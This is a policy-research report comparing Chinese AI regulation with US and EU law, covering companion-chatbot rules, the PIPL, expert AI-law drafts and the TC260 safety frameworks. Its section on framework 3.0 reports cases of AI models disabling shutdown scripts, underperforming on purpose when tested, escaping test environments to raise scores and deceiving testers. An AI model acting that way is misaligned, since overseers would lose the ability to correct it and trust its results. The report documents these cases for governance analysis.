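In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, a comparison of Chinese and American policy on artificial intimacy, Xin (2026) writes that the case prompted ethical reflection and calls for regulation around the world. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 et al., 2026), a guide from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, discusses the case together with the laws on companion chatbots in California and New York. In July 2026 Fudan University published *我们还是理性人吗？* ("Are We Still Rational Actors?"), a report on how the United States governs AI companions. All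 of these appeared after the CAC published its draft, so they show what Chinese experts were reading but not what the drafters used.

China also had a case of its own six months before the draft. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026), a legal analysis of the final rules, cites reports from June 2025 that a Chinese app called Zhumengdao had induced a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist. The national broadcaster's social media account covered the story, and the authorities summoned the company. However, Singer and Sheehan wrote in February 2026 that no incidents in China had been as highly publicised as the American ones.

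China also had wider domestic worries. *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026), a comparison of Chinese and European rules, mentions a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20 percent showed signs of dependence on AI. Observers have also linked the rules to the falling birth rate, suggesting that officials don't want young people to replace real partners with virtual ones.

#### The draft and the final rules

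The CAC's draft of 27 December 2025 covered AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. It would have required providers to watch for signs of dependence or extreme emotion and to remind users to take a break after two hours. If a user clearly spoke of suicide or self-harm, a human employee would have had to take over the conversation. The draft also barred providers from training models on users' conversations without separate consent, and from imitating an elderly user's relatives.

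On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued a final version that was easier on companies. AI Safety in China's newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compared it with the draft and found that the rules now applied only to services offering "continuous emotional interaction", with tutoring bots and productivity assistants exempt. Providers no longer had to have a human take over, but they did have to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Xin adds that the CAC deleted the ban on imitating elderly users' relatives.

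The final version was stricter for children. It bars providers from offering minors virtual partners or virtual relatives, and it requires a parent's or guardian's consent before children under 14 can use any other companion service.

The rules also bar providers from "excessively pandering to users", making them emotionally dependent, or obstructing those who want to leave. A provider needs a security assessment when it launches a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Fines can reach 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm.

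Several large companies withdrew their products rather than adapt them. Roeingh reports that Tencent's Yuanbao shut its companion service on 30 June. Alibaba's Qianwen did so on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. ByteDance's Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, gave people three months to move their data to a sister app.

#### Likeness to American state laws

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect on 5 November 2025. California's governor signed a similar law, SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Both texts were public before the CAC released its draft. Singer and Sheehan think the similarities between the Californian and Chinese rules "might not be a coincidence", given how closely Chinese experts follow American regulation.

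The table below compares the two American laws, as Xin describes them, with the final Chinese rules, as Roeingh describes them.

| | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed reminders | Every three hours, to all users, that the chatbot is not human | Every three hours, to minors, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | After two hours of continuous use, to all users |
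| Risk of suicide | Refer the user to a crisis service | Refer the user to a crisis service; publish the procedure; report yearly from July 2027 | Offer comfort and encourage the user to seek help; if life is in danger, intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | No special clause | Reasonable measures against sexually explicit material | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent under 14 |
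| Emotional dependence | No clause | No clause | Ban on inducing it |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | Lawsuits by injured users | Orders, suspensions and fines by regulators |

The timed reminders are the closest match. A rule that makes a chatbot interrupt its user after a fixed number of hours is specific enough to suggest a common source, even though the intervals differ. California requires the reminder only for minors, whereas the Chinese and New York rules apply to everyone. If the Chinese drafters used the American laws, they changed the interval and extended California's coverage beyond minors.

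Referring a suicidal user to help is weaker evidence of borrowing, because almost any regulator would think of it. Involving the user's family is a less obvious idea, but neither American law includes it.

The final Chinese rules resemble the two American laws in a second way that the December draft did not. According to Dong and Wang, both American laws define a companion chatbot partly by its continuing relationship with the user, and then list exemptions. New York, for example, exempts customer-service systems and productivity tools. The CAC's draft definition, published by the news site Huanqiu, didn't mention a continuing relationship or list any exemptions. The final definition added the word "sustained" and exempted customer service, work assistance, study and research.

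The change brought the Chinese text closer to the American ones, but Chinese companies had good reason to ask for it themselves. AI Safety in China had expected the CAC to remove requirements that would be hard for industry to meet. The CAC also did not adopt California's exemption for game characters that talk only about the game and avoid high-risk topics, though Dong and Wang now recommend that China add a similar one.

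The Californian bill originally included a clause similar to China's ban on inducing dependence. As introduced in January 2025, the bill would have made companies take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals, or otherwise encouraging them to use the service more. Xin recounts that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government action, and legislators removed the clause. A Chinese drafter could have read the earlier version, but China already limited the time minors may spend on video games and required mobile internet providers to offer a "minor mode". Singer and Sheehan see the companion rules as the first use of those tools on AI systems.

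The nearest American precedent for the ban on virtual partners is a decision by a company, Character.AI, which Sofi notes barred minors in October 2025. A People's Daily commentary on the final rules says that several companies, which it does not name, had announced limits on open-ended chat for minors, but that teenagers could easily get round them. It justifies the ban by citing lost study time, poorer social skills, and sexual or violent content in the apps.

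Article 1 of the final rules names only Chinese laws and regulations as their basis, according to a full translation by City-Yuwa, a Japanese law firm. This isn't evidence against borrowing, because Chinese regulations use Article 1 to state their legal authority, which a Californian statute couldn't provide.

American influence is "plausible" for the timed reminders and, more doubtfully, for the narrower definition, but "not shown" for the ban on inducing dependence or the ban on virtual partners for minors.

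A Chinese rule can resemble a foreign one without being borrowed from it. On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would require providers of AI companions to avoid features that simulate relationships likely to make minors emotionally dependent. This is closer to the Chinese ban on inducing dependence than anything in the New York or California laws, but the Chinese rules are five months older. If the European proposal had come first, the Chinese clause could easily have been mistaken for a borrowing from it.

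### Labels on AI-generated content

China's first labelling rule also came too early to have been borrowed from the EU's AI Act, the most obvious foreign source. Article 50 of the Act sets transparency duties, including one to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. China's rule, which covers online audio and video, dates from November 2019. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the final law (Regulation 2024/1689) dates from 2024.

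The deep synthesis rules, signed in November 2022, extended the labelling duty to AI-generated content in general. Services had to add a digital watermark to everything they generated or edited, and a conspicuous label to anything that might mislead the public. The drafters could have consulted the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which was already public, but not the final Act. They also had an earlier Chinese labelling rule to build on.

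By contrast, the EU had already adopted its Act when the CAC issued the measures that took effect on 1 September 2025, so European influence is possible. But the basic design, a visible label for people and a hidden one in the file, closely follows the combination of label and watermark in the 2022 rules, so Chinese officials did not need to look abroad for it.

The AI Act is ruled out as a source for China's 2019 rule, and borrowing is "not shown" for the later rules. American law is harder to exclude. Tencent's survey shows that bills on deepfakes were circulating in the United States and Europe by May 2020, and some may have been older than the 2019 rule. But nobody has shown that the CAC used one, and the outcry over Zao two months before the rule is enough to explain it. There is also no evidence that Europe copied China's labels. Regulators in both places wanted people to know when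 a video was fake, and a label is the obvious way to tell them.

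## European law as a model for data protection and a general AI law

Data protection is the clearest case of Chinese borrowing from Europe. China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) took effect in November 2021, three and a half years after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Both laws govern what companies and public bodies may do with information about identifiable people, and some of the PIPL's articles closely follow the GDPR's. The evidence of borrowing is much weaker for a general AI law. China doesn't have one, so European influence could so far have reached only drafts by Chinese scholars.

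### The Personal Information Protection Law

China began work on a privacy law long before the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016. According to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a set of commentaries from a project at Stanford University, a government office asked a team of scholars to study the subject in the early 2000s. They produced a draft in 2005, but the effort then stalled for years. When officials resumed it in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that the draft was no longer usable, and little of it is visible in the final law.

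In October 2020 Liu Junchen, of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, presented the first official draft. In his written explanation, he listed the EU and two intergovernmental organisations among the bodies that had already made rules on personal data, and said the draft drew fully on useful foreign practice. He didn't attribute particular articles to the GDPR, so one has to compare the texts to see what the drafters took.

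| | GDPR | PIPL |
|---|---|---|
| Reach abroad | Foreign organisations that offer goods or services to people in the EU, or monitor their behaviour there | Foreign organisations that provide products or services to people in China, or analyse their behaviour; other cases set by law |
| Grounds for using data | Six, including consent, a contract and "legitimate interests" | Seven, including consent, a contract and news reporting; no "legitimate interests" |
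| Automated decisions | Right not to be subject to a purely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, with three exceptions | Right to refuse a purely automated decision with a major effect, and to have it explained; ban on unreasonable price discrimination |
| Transfers abroad | To countries whose protection the EU considers adequate, or under safeguards such as standard contracts | Under a standard contract, a certificate or a CAC security assessment; some organisations must store data in China |
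| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover |

The clause that applies the law abroad is the best evidence of copying. The Chinese drafters chose the same two criteria as the GDPR for deciding which foreign organisations to cover, although they could have used others, such as number of users or revenue. Like the GDPR, the law also requires those organisations to appoint a local representative. China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 had no comparable clause.

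The PIPL leaves out the GDPR's "legitimate interests" ground. That ground lets companies process data without consent for purposes such as preventing fraud, as long as the person's interests and rights don't outweigh the company's. Chinese companies have no such general option, so the PIPL is stricter on this point.

Article 24 of the PIPL, on automated decisions, combines European and Chinese ideas. If a bank's software rejects a loan application without human involvement, the applicant can object under both the PIPL and the GDPR. The GDPR makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, but usually still entitles the applicant to have a person review the case. Article 24 doesn't list these exceptions.

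The ban on price discrimination in the same article responded to years of complaints from Chinese consumers that apps charged loyal customers more than new ones, a practice known as "using big data to kill regulars". Article 24 also requires companies that target marketing by algorithm to offer an option that ignores personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. China's E-Commerce Law of 2018 already had a similar rule for search results. The right to switch off recommendations, which the CAC put into its algorithm rules a few months after the PIPL was passed, therefore has a Chinese precedent.

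For transfers of personal data abroad, the drafters borrowed the European idea of a standard contract, whose terms the regulator writes in advance, and added their own controls. Operators of critical infrastructure, and organisations that hold more personal data than a limit set by the CAC, must store personal data in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. The GDPR has no general requirement to store data in Europe.

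#### Data held by the state

The PIPL applies to the government. State bodies must stay within their legal powers and collect no more data than their duties require, but they need not tell people they are processing their data if doing so would impede those duties. If a state body breaks the law, its superiors or the regulators order it to correct the problem and may discipline the officials responsible, while the large fines are for companies.

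European governments have exemptions too. The GDPR leaves police work to a separate directive and lets each member state decide whether its public bodies can be fined. The two laws differ more in who enforces them. The GDPR requires supervisory authorities that act with complete independence, whereas the PIPL gives the coordinating role to the CAC, which is part of the party-state. The Chinese drafters adopted many of the GDPR's rights without an independent body that can enforce them against the state.

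Borrowing is "documented" for China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) as a whole, because an official explanation confirms that the drafters used foreign law and names the EU. The clause that applies the law outside China almost certainly came from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but the ban on price discrimination almost certainly did not.

### How the EU AI Act sorts systems by risk

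In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then about to become president of the European Commission, called for a GDPR for AI. The result was the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, describe how it assigns duties according to what people use a system for:

- The Act prohibits a few practices, including some forms of manipulation, social scoring and certain kinds of biometric identification.
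- High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are legal, but their providers must manage risks, control the quality of data, keep technical documents, arrange for human oversight and monitor the product after sale.
- Providers of chatbots and similar systems must tell users that they are dealing with AI.
- Everything else is left to other laws.

According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), most of the Act's burden falls on the high-risk group, which the Commission's proposal estimated at 5 to 15 percent of the European AI market.

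These categories suit a product with one purpose better than they suit a model that can write a poem or screen a job application. After ChatGPT appeared, European legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models, with further duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

A Chinese law modelled on the AI Act would have a list of banned uses, a longer list of high-risk uses with duties for providers, and separate rules for the most powerful models. No Chinese regulation so far has all of these, but some expert drafts come close.

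### The expert drafts

Chinese scholars often write a complete draft law before the government publishes its own. DigiChina notes that such drafts sometimes feed directly into legislative work and sometimes lead nowhere, as the 2005 privacy draft did. Three groups had published drafts of a general AI law by April 2026.

#### Chinese Academy of Social Sciences

A team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, released the first version of its "model law" in August 2023. The law's main tool is a "negative list". A company would need a government permit to develop or release a product only if it was on the list.

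Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Chinese consultancy on AI safety, wrote in the DigiChina forum that this approach bears "some resemblance" to the AI Act because in both, the rules depend on the risk. The resemblance is limited, since under the AI Act the provider of a high-risk system usually checks for itself that the system meets the requirements, without asking the state for permission. The CASS draft is stricter about whatever is on its list, but it didn't specify how officials would draw up the list. China also has its own experience with negative lists, which it has used since 2013 to mark the industries in which it restricts foreign investment.

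The draft has special duties for "foundation models", general-purpose models trained on large amounts of data. The European Parliament had voted two months earlier for duties on foundation models, so the idea could have come from there. But Zhou describes the duty as a yearly "social responsibility report" involving an independent body made up mainly of outsiders, which is hard to find in the European text. It closely follows Article 58 of the PIPL, which requires large internet platforms to set up such a body and publish such reports. The scholars seem to have applied a Chinese rule for platforms to AI models.

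Version 3.0, released in March 2025, kept the permits. AI Safety in China reports that this version also allowed developers to train open-source models on copyrighted material from the internet unless the creators opted out. EU copyright law has had an opt-out for commercial text and data mining since 2019, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect it. The resemblance to European law is more specific here than in sorting by risk, although the European rule isn't limited to open-source models. Version 3.0 also protected whistleblowers, which AI Safety in China compares with Californian proposals rather than European ones.

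#### China University of Political Science and Law

The second group published its draft on 16 March 2024, three days after the European Parliament approved the AI Act. The drafters included Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) and Yang Jianjun of another law school. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) contrast this draft's flexible, tiered system with the centralised, precautionary CASS draft.

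AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, says the draft gives special attention to a category called "critical AI". This is the draft's closest equivalent to the EU's high-risk group. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* adds that the draft calls for closer governance of advanced systems. The draft therefore has the same broad design as the AI Act, with ordinary rules for most systems and stricter ones for a minority.

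The CUPL draft also covers matters that the AI Act leaves to other laws. According to the introduction to an English translation of Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, the draft sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse, and it protects intellectual property in works people make with the help of AI. It would let developers train on copyrighted material in most cases. This is more generous to AI companies than the European rules, which let copyright holders refuse.

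#### Nanjing University

Scholars at Nanjing University published the most recent of the three drafts, a 13-page "AI Basic Law", on 9 April 2026. It is less than half the length of the other two. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had argued for a basic law alongside three separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. The draft is meant to be the first of these four laws, so it states principles and leaves the details to ministries. The AI Act, by contrast, has more than a hundred articles and a set of annexes.

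The Nanjing draft, though, is closer to the AI Act in what it treats as risky than its length suggests. AI Safety in China reports that the draft's banned uses include the manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance. Its high-risk uses include critical infrastructure, court judgments, administrative enforcement, education, employment, finance and healthcare. Nearly all of these have a counterpart in the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which also covers migration and biometrics.

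Some provisions are recognisably Chinese. The draft bans uses that harm national security, and it counts a system as high-risk if its capacity for "social mobilization" could trigger systemic risk. That phrase closely resembles wording in the CAC's 2018 document on internet services.

European influence on the Nanjing list is "plausible" because the finished AI Act was almost two years old by then, any Chinese specialist would have known it, and the two lists overlap in detail. Influence is also "plausible" for the copyright opt-out in the third CASS draft. It is "not shown" for the CASS negative list and the CUPL tiers, because sorting by risk is too common an idea to identify a source.

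Zhejiang University added a fourth draft in the autumn of 2026. Red Star News reported that its drafters spent nearly half a year cutting the text from 174 articles to 99. According to Caixin, some scholars thought the draft answered companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. A second version followed on 7 November, with rules on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (杨, 2026) lists examples of the questions this version tries to settle, such as whether a user has to pay when an agent orders the wrong meal, and whether the user's consent is enough to let an agent use an app whose owner has refused it access. These are questions about contracts and competition between platforms, on which the AI Act gives little guidance.

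### Would the EU's compute threshold work in China?

The threshold of 10^25 operations is one of the easiest parts of the AI Act to copy, because a drafter could put it into a Chinese law unchanged. It was reportedly a compromise between European negotiators who wanted 10^24 and others who wanted 10^26. It might not pick out the right models in China.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good test because the company published the numbers. Training requires about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). Roughly two of the six are for making a prediction, and four are for working out how to improve it. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for any given token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

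6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about a third of the European threshold of 10^25, so the law would not presume that DeepSeek-V3 poses systemic risk, although it was among the strongest open models at the time. DeepSeek would have had to train it on about 45 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. The lower threshold of 10^24 would have covered it by a wide margin.

The result also depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only a small share of them for each token. Using the total in the formula gives about 6 × 10^25, which wrongly puts the model far above the threshold. A Chinese law that borrowed the threshold would also need to borrow the counting method.

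The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it. Chinese regulators would lack this power if drafters copied only the threshold.

None of the published descriptions of the three drafts mentions a compute threshold. The first CASS draft left "foundation model" undefined, the Nanjing draft's criteria concern uses and capabilities, and descriptions of the CUPL draft's "critical AI" give no figure. Chinese regulators do use numerical triggers, but those in force tend to be based on numbers of people, as in the rules on AI companions. Such triggers make sense for an agency concerned mainly with influence on the public, but they would miss a dangerous model with few users.

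### Why China has no general AI law

Several Chinese experts think a general AI law would be premature. AI Safety in China summarises two articles against such a law that state media published in April 2026. One described conditions as "not ripe" for unified national legislation, and the other called a systematic law "not advisable". They objected that such a law would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly.

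Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at CASS, gave a milder version of this argument in an interview with Legal Daily. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) includes excerpts in English, along with the views of Dai Xin of Peking University. The argument is that the risks of AI differ so much between industries that a law covering all of them would be vague, whereas a rule for one industry can be precise, and that courts, local governments and pilot schemes can test approaches first. In the fuller Chinese text in Legal Daily, Zhi says a national law depends on how well legislators understand the technology, its uses in industry and the existing rules. Zhi and the team that wrote the CASS draft work at the same academy, so it evidently has no single position.

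The argument has some force. The CAC issued a regulation on generative AI within months of ChatGPT's release, and it could narrow the companion rules between draft and final version without reopening a statute. But separate rules leave gaps. For example, the regulation on generative AI covers services to the public, so it doesn't apply to a powerful model that a company uses only internally. Zhi also wants the rules on algorithm registration and security assessments moved into higher-level legislation when the time is right.

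The legislature has so far preferred to add small provisions to existing laws. In October 2025 it amended the Cybersecurity Law to include an article on AI, which the University of Hong Kong quotes in translation. The article commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, building computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening the monitoring of risks, but it contains nothing like the AI Act's categories.

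Europe has become a less attractive example. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to as late as August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. China had already put off its own plan for a general AI law, so the European delay can't have caused that decision. It may have made waiting easier to defend, but that is a guess.

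#### The legislature's plans in late 2026

Official statements in 2026 have become more favourable to a general AI law, but they commit the legislature to little. China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026) reported that in March the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress promised only to "strengthen research" on AI legislation. Xu Anbiao, a member of the committee, told the Global Times (环球时报, 2026) that legislating on AI was a global problem and required a balance.

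The State Council's plan for the year, published in May, went further by calling for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). It also called for separate legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, so a general law would add to the narrow rules rather than replace them.

The Standing Committee's own plan matters more, because the Standing Committee decides which bills it reviews. The plan's official text (全国人大常委会, 2026) has three lists. One has 15 bills due for further review, and another has 19 due for a first review. Legislation on the "healthy development" of AI appears only on the third list, which covers preparatory projects. The responsible bodies are to research and draft these, and the Standing Committee will review them "as circumstances allow".

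The difference between the lists had practical consequences. On 6 November the Standing Committee passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and the Antarctic, and a revised Water Law, all from the first two lists. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) mentions no AI law among the bills adopted. On 3 November the planning commission had promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, but according to Legal 500, no official draft has appeared.

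The Standing Committee normally reviews a bill three times, and the PIPL took ten months from its first reading to its adoption. Even at that quick pace, an AI bill could hardly pass before the second half of 2027.

### Testing the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. In a *de facto* effect, companies that have adapted a product to EU law sell the same version elsewhere because making two would cost more. In a *de jure* effect, other governments adopt similar laws. The PIPL is a fairly good example of this.

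In August 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung tried to predict whether the AI Act would have similar effects. They thought a *de jure* effect was more likely in China than in the United States, because China had already adopted many EU-inspired laws. But they also thought China was unlikely to protect individuals from the state's use of AI, and that the AI rules it had already passed left less room for European ones.

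More than four years later, the main prediction has not come true at the level of national law. The American side of the comparison doesn't support it either, since Colorado passed a law on "high-risk" AI systems in May 2024, though legislators later postponed its start. Siegmann and Anderljung compared likelihoods and didn't say that China would pass such a law by 2026, so this is evidence against their prediction but doesn't refute it.

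Siegmann and Anderljung were more accurate about the limits of the EU's influence. They expected governments to copy the EU mainly where it had moved first and where they shared its concerns. Neither condition was really met in China. The CAC published its draft on recommendation algorithms only four months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and its main concern was online content, whereas the Act combines product safety with fundamental rights. Commercial pressure to follow the EU was probably weak too. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that companies often make separate products for the Chinese market, so they can comply with EU law in Europe without changing what they sell in China.

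The AI Act's approach to risk has spread more widely than its legal duties. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this "reasonably likely". All three expert drafts apply stricter rules to riskier systems, as does TC260's voluntary safety framework, which grades risks by severity. But for most of these texts, nobody has shown that the EU was the source.

Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction about the state's use of AI will prove too pessimistic if the government adopts four articles in the Nanjing draft that would constrain how public bodies use AI. The PIPL already places some limits on these bodies' use of data. The official plans for 2026 don't indicate whether the government will adopt the four articles.

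## Catastrophic risk in China's AI safety frameworks

The rules and draft laws discussed so far mostly concern AI's effects on its users, workers and public opinion. Chinese regulators have addressed larger dangers, such as an AI system that helps terrorists build a weapon or that nobody can switch off, in a voluntary document, TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 has released a version each September since 2024, with an official English translation. All three versions are organized around risks, technical countermeasures and governance measures, so comparing them shows fairly well when each concern first appeared.

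### Version 1.0: a sentence about losing control

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides risks into those inherent in the technology, such as biased training data, and those that come from using it. Uncontrollable AI is the last risk listed, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and upheaval in the social order. The framework gives it one sentence, which describes a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans.

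A table at the end matches every risk to technical countermeasures. The only one it lists for uncontrollable AI is emergency controls for systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure. Emergency controls in a power station would do little to stop an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere.

The framework says more about weapons. It warns that AI could help non-experts obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. (English-speaking specialists usually add radiological weapons and call the group CBRN.) It advises developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training sets, and calls for better tracing of what people use AI systems for. It also proposes mandatory registration for AI systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, but doesn't specify the threshold.

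Version 1.0 doesn't discuss agents or AI that improves itself. Its only point about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, is that flaws in a foundation model spread to models built from it. Elsewhere, it recommends releasing more AI technology as open source.

### Version 2.0: a principle and an off switch

The preface to the September 2025 version attributes the update to progress "beyond expectation", including better reasoning models and small open models that are cheap to run. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes a new governing principle of trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. The scenario from version 1.0 remains, but now begins with a sudden "leap" in intelligence.

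The countermeasures are also more concrete. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to a new appendix that would keep final decisions with humans, and "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

Version 2.0 attributes the weapons risk to training data so broad that it includes some basic knowledge of weapons, and to retrieval tools that let a model look up more before it answers. It still recommends excluding weapons data from training, although this does not address material that the model retrieves later.

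Sheehan and Singer call the passages on open-weight models the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. One risk is that criminals will find it easier to train "malicious models". The proposed remedy is only to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, with reason, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

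Version 2.0 also added a third category, "derivative" risks, for effects on society as a whole, such as lost jobs and heavy electricity use. The 2024 text of version 1.0 has only two categories, although Geopolitechs attributes the third to it too.

### Version 3.0: self-improvement, agents and deception

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of "recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI helps to make better AI, which then speeds up the next round. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology will develop at a speed or in a direction that people can't foresee or control. Version 2.0 described a "leap" that might happen one day, whereas version 3.0 describes a trend that has already begun. The principles now also include research on internationally agreed norms for "catastrophic risks".

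Agents receive the most new material. A nine-page appendix, in a Chinese text of fewer than fifty pages, sets out how to manage their risks. The main text lists four kinds of agent risk: identity and permissions, planning, tool calls and memory. A further item describes an agent that decides by itself to attack another computer system to finish a legitimate task. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that what agents do in virtual space now has real-world effects. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) has excerpts from the interview.

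Version 3.0 also treats some loss of control as a present defect in models. Its first group of risks includes made-up answers and models that get round safeguards, deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives three cases from unnamed "industry reports". In one, a model disabled the script meant to shut it down. In another, a model detected that it was being tested and deliberately did worse. In the third, a model broke out of its test environment and into a real outside system to get a better score. Version 3.0 still classes the complete escape of AI from human control as a derivative risk.

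The drafters now compare open-weight and closed models. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and the developer can't repair every copy. But the developer of a closed model sets its safeguards alone, by rules that outsiders can't easily check. The comparison is fair, but it also suits China, whose developers have promoted open-weight models while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. The day before the release, China's state security minister named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible threats to Chinese infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

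### How the risk grading works

Version 1.0 called for grading AI systems but gave no method. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European standards project in China, describes the method TC260 added in 2025. A grader considers where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it, and assigns one of five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. Version 3.0 keeps the three factors and says countermeasures should match the level.

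Suppose an electricity company has an agent that predicts demand and switches power between districts serving 30 million people.

- **Use:** A mistake could cut off hospitals, so this factor points to a high level.
- **Intelligence:** The agent plans several steps ahead and acts without waiting for an engineer, which also points to a high level.
- **Scale:** It affects a whole province, so this factor is high too.

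A grader would probably choose "major" or "extremely serious". If the company used the same model only to answer questions about bills in one town, the grade might be "low". The grade therefore applies to a particular use of a model rather than to the model itself. Graders could easily disagree about cases in between, such as an agent that only advises the engineers. Sheehan and Singer call the system high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and note that TC260 wants each industry's regulators to adapt it.

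Foreign developers' safety policies mostly grade the model itself. METR, an American testing group, compiled its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample policy, from a draft EU code of practice and material published by leading developers. The August 2025 version sets tiers by a model's capabilities and attaches safeguards to each tier. A model that could guide a novice through making a bioweapon would reach a high tier even if it had no customers. Under the Chinese method, the same model in a laboratory with ten users would score low on scale and perhaps on use, and only the intelligence factor would raise its grade. The Chinese method therefore shares, in a milder form, the weakness of the CAC's user-number triggers.

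The EU's AI Act, which also grades uses, is a more likely foreign source for the Chinese grading than METR's sample. A 2024 Chinese law article, *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理*, urged China to learn from the Act's tiers and to set up regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can test products under supervision with some relief from the rules. Version 3.0 includes both ideas.

But the grading has a close domestic precedent. Since the 2000s China has sorted computer systems into five security levels according to how much a failure would harm citizens, public order and national security. TC260, a cybersecurity committee, writes the standards for that scheme, so it had little need to take the idea of five levels from the EU's AI Act, which is usually described as having four tiers. Borrowing is therefore "not shown" for the grading.

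### Comparing the wording with foreign documents

#### Weapons and cyberattacks

The closest match is with the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by the dangerous things such a model might make possible. Eleven months later, version 1.0 included an item on the misuse of "dual-use items and technologies". The table compares the order's wording with TC260's official English translation.

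| | Biden's order, October 2023 | TC260, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | "security, national economic security, national public health or safety" | "national security, economic security, and public health security" |
| Who gains the ability | "non-experts" | "non-experts" |
| What they could do | "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" | "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" |
| Which weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and missiles |
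| How cyberattacks work | "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | "automatic vulnerability discovering and exploiting" |
| Whom they hit | "a wide range of potential targets" | "a wide range of potential targets" |

Two committees working independently would be very unlikely to choose the same four verbs in the same order and then mention the same kind of cyberattack, even if both worried about amateurs and bioweapons. The verbs are in the same order in the Chinese original, so the translator didn't create the similarity.

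Version 1.0 adapts the passage. "Dual-use items" is a term from China's export-control law, and Chinese export controls have long grouped missiles with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The American definition had a third part, on models that use deception to escape human oversight. Version 1.0 has no equivalent, but version 3.0 includes deception of testers.

Nobody involved has confirmed the source, so by the standard used throughout this report, the borrowing is "plausible". The evidence is much stronger than for New York's directory, where an adviser recalled the model but the texts share no distinctive wording. The drafters may have taken the definition from another American document that repeated it, rather than from the order itself, but the wording would still be American.

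#### Loss of control

The list in version 1.0 (resources, copying, power) also has foreign predecessors. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that outside testers had checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. That November, China joined 27 other countries and the EU in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "unintended issues of control" but is too general to have been the source of the list.

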